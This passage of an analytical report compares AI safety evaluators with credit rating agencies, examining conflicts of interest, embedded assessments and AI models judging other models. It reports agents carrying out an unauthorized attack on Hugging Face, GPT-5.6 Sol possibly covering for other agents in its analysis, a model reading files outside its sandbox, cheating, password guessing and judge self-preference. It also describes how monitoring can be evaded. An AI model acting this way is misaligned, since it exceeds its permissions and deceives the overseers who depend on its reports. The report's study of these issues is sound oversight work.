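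The summary for Opus 5.5 appeared in the model's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. METR stated that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development, and added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Both statements can be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's could easily think that an outsider had confirmed the result.

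METR did its other work in 2026 under different conditions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and none of the four companies had the right to approve the published report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) commented for METR on a risk assessment that Anthropic wrote itself. The evaluators saw far more internal information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

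| METR's work | What the developer had the right to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact its own non-public information, or leave without any announcement | Companies removed some supporting detail |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve the post, and block conclusions based on non-public information | METR changed no conclusions |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Review and edit the summary | METR signed off on the final text |
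| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes |
| AI R&D assessment at Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

On this record, developers have rarely used their rights to change what METR concluded. But an evaluator who knows that a developer has a veto may still avoid writing anything likely to provoke it. To detect this, outsiders would need to compare the first draft with the published version, just as they would need preliminary credit ratings to detect an agency giving in to a bank.

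Anthropic said its redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. But readers can't examine most of the evidence behind those conclusions, so they must trust METR's judgment. Deeper access makes an evaluator better informed, but it also makes the evaluator's conclusions harder for anyone else to check.

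### Access dependence

Access dependence means that an evaluator can see the assessed party's systems, data or staff only as long as that party consents. Refusing fees doesn't remove this dependence, because the evaluator can't do its job without access.

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still lose money by criticizing them. Suppose donors give it $20 million a year, $8 million of it because the evaluator can examine two leading developers from the inside. A harsh report carries a 25 percent chance that one of them won't invite the evaluator back, which would lose it half of the $8 million. The expected cost of the report is $1 million a year.

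An evaluator can feel this pressure without caring about money. An evaluator who believes that inspections prevent disasters has a public-spirited reason to soften a minor criticism today to keep access to the company next year, when the models will be more dangerous. Doing so once may even be the right choice, but over many reports it would bias what the public learns.

METR described this pressure in its Frontier Risk Report, writing that it relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary good practice.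 Avoiding comparisons is a bigger drawback, because customers and regulators would particularly like to know which developer is most careful.

Companies could also leave the project quietly before approving the use of their information. Readers of the report know that four companies took part, but they cannot tell whether a fifth joined and dropped out. A bank that disliked a preliminary credit rating could withdraw in much the same way.

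Most frontier developers, like the banks that arranged structured products, can prevent a full outside assessment by withholding information. Developers took part in 12 of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download. Outsiders can also test a closed model after its release, but without the developer's consent they can't see internal incidents or how the company monitors its own AI agents. METR noted in its report on Sol that it could not check from outside whether a model had merely learned to evade monitoring.

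Developers can also shop for evaluators, much as issuers shopped for ratings. If three honest groups disagree about how dangerous a model is, and the developer gives access only to the most optimistic one, the public never hears from the other two.

### A standard for independence

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed it. They want developers to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees. They also say a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. They want evaluators to be free to publish their findings after a time-limited process in which the company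 may redact only certain things, such as trade secrets or information that threatens security.

These conditions permit a flat fee, but an evaluator paid this way can still lose future work, as can a credit rating agency paid up front. The letter deals with part of this problem by calling for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unwelcome result. It doesn't say whether a company's decision not to rehire an evaluator counts as retaliation.

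The Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, with a checklist for evaluators. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have had organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The checklist has a question about whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which all evaluate AI systems, were among the first to adopt the standard.

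Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued that most of the Forum's members could not be truly independent. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He applied a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He suggested that people would be suspicious of a similar network around oil or tobacco companies.

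People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He answered in a second post on December 3, 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the standard:

- The employment question covers only current jobs. An evaluator can answer "no" a week after leaving the developer, or while considering a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually ask about several past years, and the journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.
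- The ban on control applies to the developer under assessment, not to its competitors. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't forbid it.
- The checklist has no specific question that would reveal shares held by an evaluator's sister.
- Evaluators may worry that a critical report will cost them future access, and AEF-1 has no remedy for this.

The gap on employment has already mattered. During the October assessment, one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". METR had not hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman cites the assessment's own disclosures for them. But a standard should not depend on evaluators volunteering information the checklist doesn't cover. A question about recent employment and pending offers would be easy to add.

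His example of the second gap is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in the company in 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. He notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An evaluator under a competitor's influence might also be too harsh, much as a short seller would prefer a credit rating that is too low. Disclosure helps more here than with access dependence, because readers can at least tell which way to adjust the findings.

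The argument about donors is harder to assess. Funding ties and past jobs give a reason for doubt, but they don't show that anyone changed a conclusion. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because some of these donors give out of concern that AI is dangerous and might welcome an alarming report. Excluding everyone who has worked at a frontier developer would also remove many of the people who know where to look for problems.

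### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-level access. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

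By October 15 Anthropic had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", and METR was to publish the results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator embedded in a company seems unlikely to be fully independent operationally, since the company provides everything the evaluator studies.

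OpenAI announced its own program a month later. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their work is limited in time and subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception.

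In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agreed that it did not amount to employee-level access, but he praised the choice of assessors and thought it plausible that OpenAI had met the weaker commitment in the accord. If so, a company can honor the accord while choosing its own evaluators, how long they stay, and what they study.

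One term of the OpenAI pilot makes these limits less harmful by allowing Apollo Research to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. People who know that an evaluator saw only part of a company are less likely to treat its report as a judgment of the whole company.

### Certificates with legal force

Several American laws and bills would formalize outside assessment of AI developers. The usual model is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that checks developers under a government license. Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than any agency and can update their standards faster than a legislature can. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which criticizes the idea, points out that in most versions the developer would choose and pay its IVO, as a bond issuer chooses and pays its rating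 agency.

| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill, not law | Would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers |
| Connecticut's AI law | Enacted in spring 2026 | Lets the state approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years, and their certificates help a company in court |
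| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Failed | Would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards |

The law firm Morrison Foerster says the Illinois law is the first state law to require such audits. AI Frontiers reports that SB 813 failed in this year's session but expects similar proposals to return. Virginia has told a state commission to study the IVO model.

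The schemes differ in what a developer gains by passing. Passing a required audit lets a developer keep operating, so there will be demand for audits however little they reveal. A certificate that helps in court is worth money more directly. In both cases the certificate carries something like the regulatory license that Partnoy described in credit ratings.

Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages, and a certificate would reduce this by $20 million. One IVO approves 90 percent of applicants and another approves 60 percent. Applying to the lenient IVO is worth $18 million to the developer on average, and applying to the strict one is worth $12 million, so the developer would pay up to $6 million more for the lenient one even if no customer believed its certificate. If certificates did not reduce liability, they would be valuable only if customers or investors trusted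 them, and the strict IVO might then have the advantage.

Having several IVOs also gives a developer several chances to get certified. If each of Connecticut's five possible IVOs wrongly approved an unsafe system 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a developer that applied to all five would have a 41 percent chance of getting at least one certificate. The state could prevent this by making developers disclose every application. In practice the IVOs would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a developer would gain less by applying to more of them, but all five would tend to be wrong about the same systems.

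Government licensing is a safeguard because the state can withdraw its approval from an IVO that certifies unsafe systems. American regulators could also have withdrawn the rating agencies' status, but the agencies kept it after the crisis. How well licensing works depends on whether officials can tell that an IVO is too lenient before something goes wrong. Connecticut's design limits the damage by giving certified companies some help in court rather than complete protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

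### Other ways to appoint and pay auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to help fund it. The plan resembles the clearinghouse that Congress considered for credit ratings. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning auditors can work when they are also paid centrally and their work is checked for accuracy.

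Having a clearinghouse assign evaluators would stop a developer from choosing the most reassuring one or dropping a critical one. This would be less effective if participation were voluntary, because the developers with the most to hide could stay out. Congress could make participation a condition of some benefit, but that would create another regulatory license. Few groups can audit a frontier developer, so the clearinghouse might have only one or two to choose from for some subjects. The proposed remedy is to fund new auditors, which would take years.

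Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that private auditors under government oversight are a better choice than an agency that does the testing itself, because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. The same decisions could expose the clearinghouse to political pressure over which auditors it accredits. Assigning auditors at random would make it harder for officials to favor anyone, but officials would still decide which auditors are in the pool.

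A pooled fund is a more modest change. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start. An evaluator could then criticize one company without losing that company's fee. Evaluators might still hesitate to criticize the whole industry, and the fund would not improve their access to the AI systems they assess.

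Governments can make evaluators less dependent on AI companies for access by making it a legal duty. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an American nonprofit, a draft of the detailed rules covers model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the computers that run the model, and every level of access that a company's own employees have. An evaluator with this right doesn't need to stay on good terms with the company to get access. But a company can comply with the letter of such a rule and still be slow or unhelpful, and evaluators learn a good deal from staff who talk to them willingly. The Commission also needs people skilled enough to use the access.

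Another proposal would label each audit by its depth. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. The labels would help prevent people from mistaking ten days of remote testing for a full investigation. But a level describes how thoroughly the auditor looked, not what it found, and a developer could advertise a low level as if it were a safety grade. Most developers would also choose the cheapest level that satisfied their customers. A rule could set a minimum level for the most capable models, if enough auditors were able to perform audits at that level.

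AI Frontiers argues for mandatory liability insurance instead. A developer would have to buy coverage for the harm its systems might cause, and the insurer would assess the risk before setting a price. An insurer whose assessment was too lenient would lose its own money, as the insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories would have if its testing had been lax.

Relying on insurers deals directly with the conflict of interest, but it works best for harms that are frequent and not too large. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an AI system causes $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. An insurer with $5 billion of capital can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year, and it has a financial reason to care about only a twentieth of the expected harm. Governments could require more capital or spread the risk over many insurers,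 but the public would still bear losses above some size.

Insurers also lack a record of past AI disasters on which to base their prices. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem because their record of house prices was short. An insurer that wrongly believes a disaster is nearly impossible will charge too little and win business from more careful competitors, perhaps for many years. Insurers also do not need to publish what they learn. The public might learn something from the premium, but only if the law required companies to disclose it.

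### Where the comparison with ratings is weak

AI evaluators do far fewer assessments than rating agencies did. METR's list has 15 entries for three and a half years, fewer than the number of mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA on an average working day in 2006. No developer can offer METR a stream of profitable deals in return for leniency. But OpenAI and Anthropic made all the models in the 12 evaluations that involved a developer. An evaluator that lost access to one of these two developers would lose a much larger share of its work than a rating agency that offended one mortgage bank.

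AI safety has no equivalent of the credit rating scale from AAA down to default. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that developers don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Without a common scale, regulators can't easily write a grade into hundreds of rules, so AI certificates don't yet have the automatic value that a AAA rating had. The lack of a scale also makes lenient evaluators harder to catch. Griffin and Tang could show that an agency had departed from its own standards because those standards gave a default probability for each grade, but nobody can make the same check on a statement that a risk is "low".

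The evaluators' motives differ too. Unlike Moody's, METR has no shareholders, and its staff don't earn bonuses for favorable reports. They may have careers to think about, as the job talks with Anthropic show, and they need developers to give them access. These pressures are weaker than those on a rating agency in 2006, but no study has measured how much they affect the results.

The best evidence that the pressures have not overwhelmed METR is that it has published findings that developers would not have chosen. It reported the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in a post that OpenAI had to approve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The Frontier Risk Report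 concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that would be hard to stop.

An evaluator can publish unwelcome details without reaching an unwelcome verdict, however. Moody's publicly warned about weakening mortgage loans while it continued to rate the securities AAA. None of these METR reports concluded that a model was too dangerous to use or release, so developers have not yet had to decide whether to give further access to an evaluator whose findings would keep them from using or releasing a model.

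## Using AI systems to certify AI safety

Testing a frontier model can produce more text than people could read, so evaluators now leave much of the work to other AI systems, which run the tests, search the results and often draft the findings. An AI-dependent evaluator is a person or organization whose safety assessment relies substantially on this kind of analysis. Such an evaluator can reach wrong conclusions because the AI analysis was wrong, even if nobody has paid or pressured the people involved.

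The danger depends partly on whose model does the analysis. A developer can use one of its models to assess the next, as Anthropic does. An outside evaluator can rely on a model made by the company it is investigating, as METR did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. An evaluator can also compare answers from several developers' models, in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

### A model assesses its successor

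Anthropic's system card of September 1, 2026 covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Its broadest test of behavior is an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, with most scenarios written by people. In each session, an investigator model tried to draw out bad behavior by playing the user and setting up tools and their results. The judge, the predecessor model Claude Mythos 5, then read the session and scored it on several dozen scales for behaviors such as deceiving users or bypassing human approval. Mythos 5 was also an investigator, as was a version of it without safeguards.

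The audit rated Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, and better than Mythos 5. A judge that simply favored the newest product would have rated Mythos 5.1 best. But all three are Claude models, and a judge equally lenient toward all of them would still have produced the audit's order, just as credit ratings can rank bonds correctly and all be too high. Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

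Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section, which covers whether the model acts against the intentions of its developer and users. Mythos 5 could read many of the company's internal discussions and was asked to find anything important that the draft misrepresented or left out. It judged the draft accurate and "unusually candid" but had three reservations. The draft reported one incident but mentioned two similar observations, which staff had grouped with it, only in aggregate. It also omitted a borderline test result and gave an incomplete list of the audit's blind spots.

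Anthropic published the review with a reply. The company said it needed other organizations' permission to describe the two observations and regarded the omitted result as statistical noise. It also said the missing blind spots mainly concerned behavior too rare to measure with any practical number of tests.

This review gave readers something new, because outside evaluators can rarely check whether a company's report matches what its staff say to each other. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided whether to publish the result. Comparing a report with internal discussions also can't reveal a problem that nobody at the company has noticed.

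Anthropic's system card for another model, published on June 30, 2026, also has a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who was concerned that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. Wildeford also noted that Anthropic, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. A model that helps repair its own test could introduce a mistake that favors it, even if no one intends this.

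A predecessor is also usually less capable than the model it assesses. Anthropic had used older models to look for loopholes in the simulated computer tasks on which it trains new ones, but they missed some that Mythos 5.1 later found during training. When Anthropic checked again, it found that about half of these training environments rewarded cheating or left a way to cheat. It has since found that weaker models catch more loopholes when given much more computing time and better instructions, so a less capable predecessor can still be useful as a checker.

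### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test took part in an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did and why. They published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

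OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 through July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the agents' behavior. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behavior had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also left out related events before and after those dates, some of which OpenAI had described publicly. The investigation could therefore explain the attack without showing how likely another one was.

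As usual, METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth in the six days. Few nonprofits could afford that much for a week's work. An evaluator that depends on such credits needs the developer's goodwill to get its tools as well as its evidence.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while METR's private report had over 100. METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. This gave the company more influence than a check for confidential information would have.

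The original plan was for two days of work. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more transcripts, for a total of about 1,300. To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This is a good way to test evidence selected by the company under investigation, but it worked because OpenAI cooperated. METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not test the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated that model.

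The investigators could not have read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (word fragments) long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them all. METR therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sol had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, attributed roughly 5 percent of the activity to Sol. The copies that analyzed the transcripts had not joined the attack, but they came from the same training as those that had. The investigators checked some of the copies' work by hand, but the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and was often hard to follow, so they had to defer substantially to Sol.

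METR described three limits that this placed on its findings:

- **Uncaught errors.** One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. METR expects that there are other errors it has not found.
- **Sympathetic summaries.** Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had given a malicious change a harmless description, and Sol's account failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying.
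- **Possible deception.** Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognized as out of bounds, and METR could not rule out that it had covered for them in its analysis. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have.

Some of Sol's errors made the incident look milder, but METR warned that Sol may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes, but no team could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available. Without AI, the investigators would have had to read a small sample.

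The investigators also felt the pressure of depending on developers for access, which METR had already acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote in a footnote that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this had affected some judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It still stood by its substantive claims and conclusions. The report partly supports this defense, since it describes large-scale misconduct by OpenAI's agents and is open about the weaknesses of its own method. But readers can't judge how far Sol's summaries shaped what METR believed in the first place.

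### Training in place of a fee

An AI model collects no fee, owns no shares and doesn't need next year's contract, so the best documented cause of generous bond ratings is absent. A developer could still make a model lenient through training, which adjusts the model until its outputs score well with the developer's graders. If the graders preferred reassuring assessments, the model would learn to write them. Unlike a bank paying a rating agency, the developer could cause this leniency without knowing it.

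Neither Anthropic's system card nor METR's report shows that a developer has done this, but training does reward unwanted behavior by accident. Anthropic found that some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks began with a login screen but supplied no password, so training rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic later tested Claude models on tasks that did not have this flaw in training, and every model tried to guess login details every time.

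Whoever writes an evaluator's instructions can also influence the result. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than its recent predecessors to assert things it recognized as false when its instructions called for this and it considered the harm low. A company could exploit such a tendency by telling an AI evaluator to emphasize the positive. Publishing the instructions would let outsiders check for this.

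A model might also favor its own work, or that of related models, without being told to. Researchers have measured this mainly on ordinary tasks such as answering questions. Self-preference is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may actually be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model competing with a much weaker one could correctly prefer its own answer every time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the score a judge gives its own answer with a separate "gold" judgment of that answer's quality. If the gold score is 7 and the judge gives itself 8, the extra point counts as self-preference, however bad the competing answer was.

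Experiments that control for answer quality have found bias in some models but not others. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the quality justified, and Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from the same family. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias toward their own answers, Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, and the Llama and Mistral judges did not favor their families. The effects were small. In a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, the bias was equivalent to a score difference of about 0.02, so it would matter only when two models were very close.

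*UDA* (2025) found a much wider range by comparing each judge's rating of its own answers with other judges' ratings of them. The difference ran from −38 to +90 percent on the Arena Hard question set and from −21 to +56 percent on the researchers' own dataset. Hiding the names did not solve the problem, because large models tended to favor their own answers more when the answers were anonymous than when the real names appeared, while small models did the reverse.

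A developer that uses an old model to assess a new one should worry most about bias toward successors. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that LLaVA-1.5-13B tended to favor later models in its family. Nine of the 12 scores that Qwen models gave one another were higher than expected. This is only suggestive, since at least nine would be higher about 7 percent of the time if each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than expected. GPT-4o showed little bias toward itself.

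In a test closer to safety work, Anthropic gave Claude transcripts of unacceptable behavior and said either that Claude had produced them or that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told the author was Claude, by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. The difference is reassuringly small, but the test measures only the effect of the label. A judge that shares the author's habits could overlook the same faults under either label, as Sol seems to have done when it sided with the agents it was reading about.

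### Choosing among models, prompts and runs

Shopping for a favorable opinion is much easier with AI evaluators than with rating agencies. A bond issuer pays for every preliminary opinion and has only a few agencies to ask. A developer can rerun an AI evaluator in minutes, with a new prompt or a different model, and publish the best result.

If an AI evaluator wrongly clears an unsafe system 10 percent of the time, 20 independent runs have about an 88 percent chance of clearing it at least once. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt would probably make many of the same errors, which lowers that chance. Changing the model or the prompt introduces different errors and raises the chance again, much as asking a third rating agency raises the best published rating.

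Small changes in what an evaluator looks for can change a headline figure a lot. When METR used an AI classifier to look for agents interested in tampering with their own records, it found that at least 20 percent were. Earlier searches with looser criteria had produced estimates of around 50 percent. METR published both figures, but a company that published only one would have given a very different impression.

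To test whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out a harmful side task without an AI monitor noticing, Anthropic searched automatically for the prompts that made the model hardest to catch, and reported the worst result. Reporting the worst result makes sense when testing a safeguard. The search markedly raised nearly every model's success rate, which suggests that a developer could also make its models look much safer by choosing prompts that make them easy to catch.

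An evaluator often has honest reasons to change its prompts. METR changed its prompts during the investigation because the early results were poor. An outsider who sees only the final version can't tell this apart from shopping for a favorable result. But evaluators can record every run automatically, whereas a banker's phone call to a rating analyst may leave no trace. An evaluator could fix the prompt and the number of runs in advance, and publish all the results along with any later changes. This would do more to curb shopping than the disclosure rules for preliminary credit ratings could.

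### Models from several developers

If a model might share the blind spots of related models, an evaluator can add a model from another company. How much this helps depends on how correlated the models' errors are, meaning how much they tend to fail together. Suppose two models each miss 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If their blind spots coincide, both will miss the same 10 percent, and the second model will raise confidence without catching any more faults. The same arithmetic applies to the senior tranche of two bonds.

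| Correlation between the two evaluators' misses | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.44 | 50 |
| 1 (identical blind spots) | 100 |

Experiments suggest that using models from different developers helps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, which supports mixing developers. But they were also more correlated between accurate models, so the models that an evaluator would most want to use are the least independent of each other.

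*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports less encouraging results than earlier work. When models judged which of two answers was better, judgments by models from different providers were about as correlated as judgments by models from the same provider. These results may differ from earlier ones because choosing between answers is a different task from answering questions, or because newer models have grown more alike. Different companies' models can learn from much of the same data and go through similar training.

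*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. However, an "error" here is a disagreement with human raters. If the raters followed unwritten conventions or disagreed among themselves, all the AI judges could look wrong without sharing a real blind spot.

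*Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine judges gave about as much independent information as two. If every pair of judges had the same correlation ρ, a standard formula would make the nine worth 9/(1 + 8ρ) independent judges, which equals two when ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, a second evaluator would reduce the missed faults in the table from 100 to 50, compared with 10 if it were independent.

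None of these experiments measured how often models miss the same safety problems, so the correlation for safety problems could be higher or lower. An evaluator that wants a second opinion should therefore measure this overlap rather than assume that a model from a different company is independent. People may be a better second check than another model, at least on a sample. METR's view that a human researcher would have avoided most of Sol's errors suggests that people and models miss somewhat different problems.

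### Replaceable evaluators and unseen failures

A rating agency that inflates ratings risks its future income, but an AI model has no income to lose. The people who rely on the model do, and METR, for example, would suffer if Sol's analysis turned out to be badly wrong. Concern for their reputations gives these people a reason to check the model, but it doesn't affect how the model behaves.

A model's track record also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 favored transcripts labeled as Claude's. The next models showed no clear bias of this kind, but it returned in Mythos 5.1, so anyone who had relied on its predecessors' record would have been wrong on this point. Rating agencies face a similar problem when they rate a new type of security, but AI developers release new models every few months. Replacing models also has an advantage, because a developer that finds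 a fault can correct it in every copy at once, which no agency can do with its analysts.

Any evaluator is easier to trust if its failures become known. A bond default is public, though it may take years to happen. When an AI evaluator overlooks a dangerous action, the record may sit in storage. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 for Anthropic found that in one of thousands of trials the model had read files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The partner searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident as minor because the model had altered nothing outside the test and had not tried to hide its actions. But it acknowledged that outsiders, rather than its internal tests, had caught this incident and other recent ones.

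Rare behavior is especially easy to miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000. An audit of 4,100 sessions has about a one in three chance of containing at least one example, and the judge would still have to recognize it. If the model then handled 100 million sessions for customers, the behavior would occur about 10,000 times.

To exploit this, a model would have to deliberately keep its misbehavior rare, which seems difficult for current models. Anthropic told several models to take a particular action 1 percent of the time. None took it once in 4,000 attempts unless the instructions supplied a source of randomness or a method for producing it. Accidental failures are a greater concern for now because they can be rare without any planning.

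### Planting known faults

People can test an AI evaluator before real failures appear by putting known faults into a large set of transcripts and counting how many it finds. Nobody could test a rating agency's AAA grades this way, because nobody knows a bond's true risk.

An evaluator that catches all of 100 planted faults might still have a true miss rate above zero, because it could have been lucky. If it missed 3 percent of such faults, the chance of catching all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or a little under 5 percent, so the result puts the miss rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. When no faults are missed, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of faults, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 faults without a miss.

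This limit applies only to faults like the planted ones. If 80 percent of real faults resemble them and the evaluator detects none of the other 20 percent, it could miss more than a fifth of all faults and still find every planted one. Test designers can plant only faults they have thought of. A test built from the local housing slumps of the 1990s would not have shown how a credit rating model handled a national slump.

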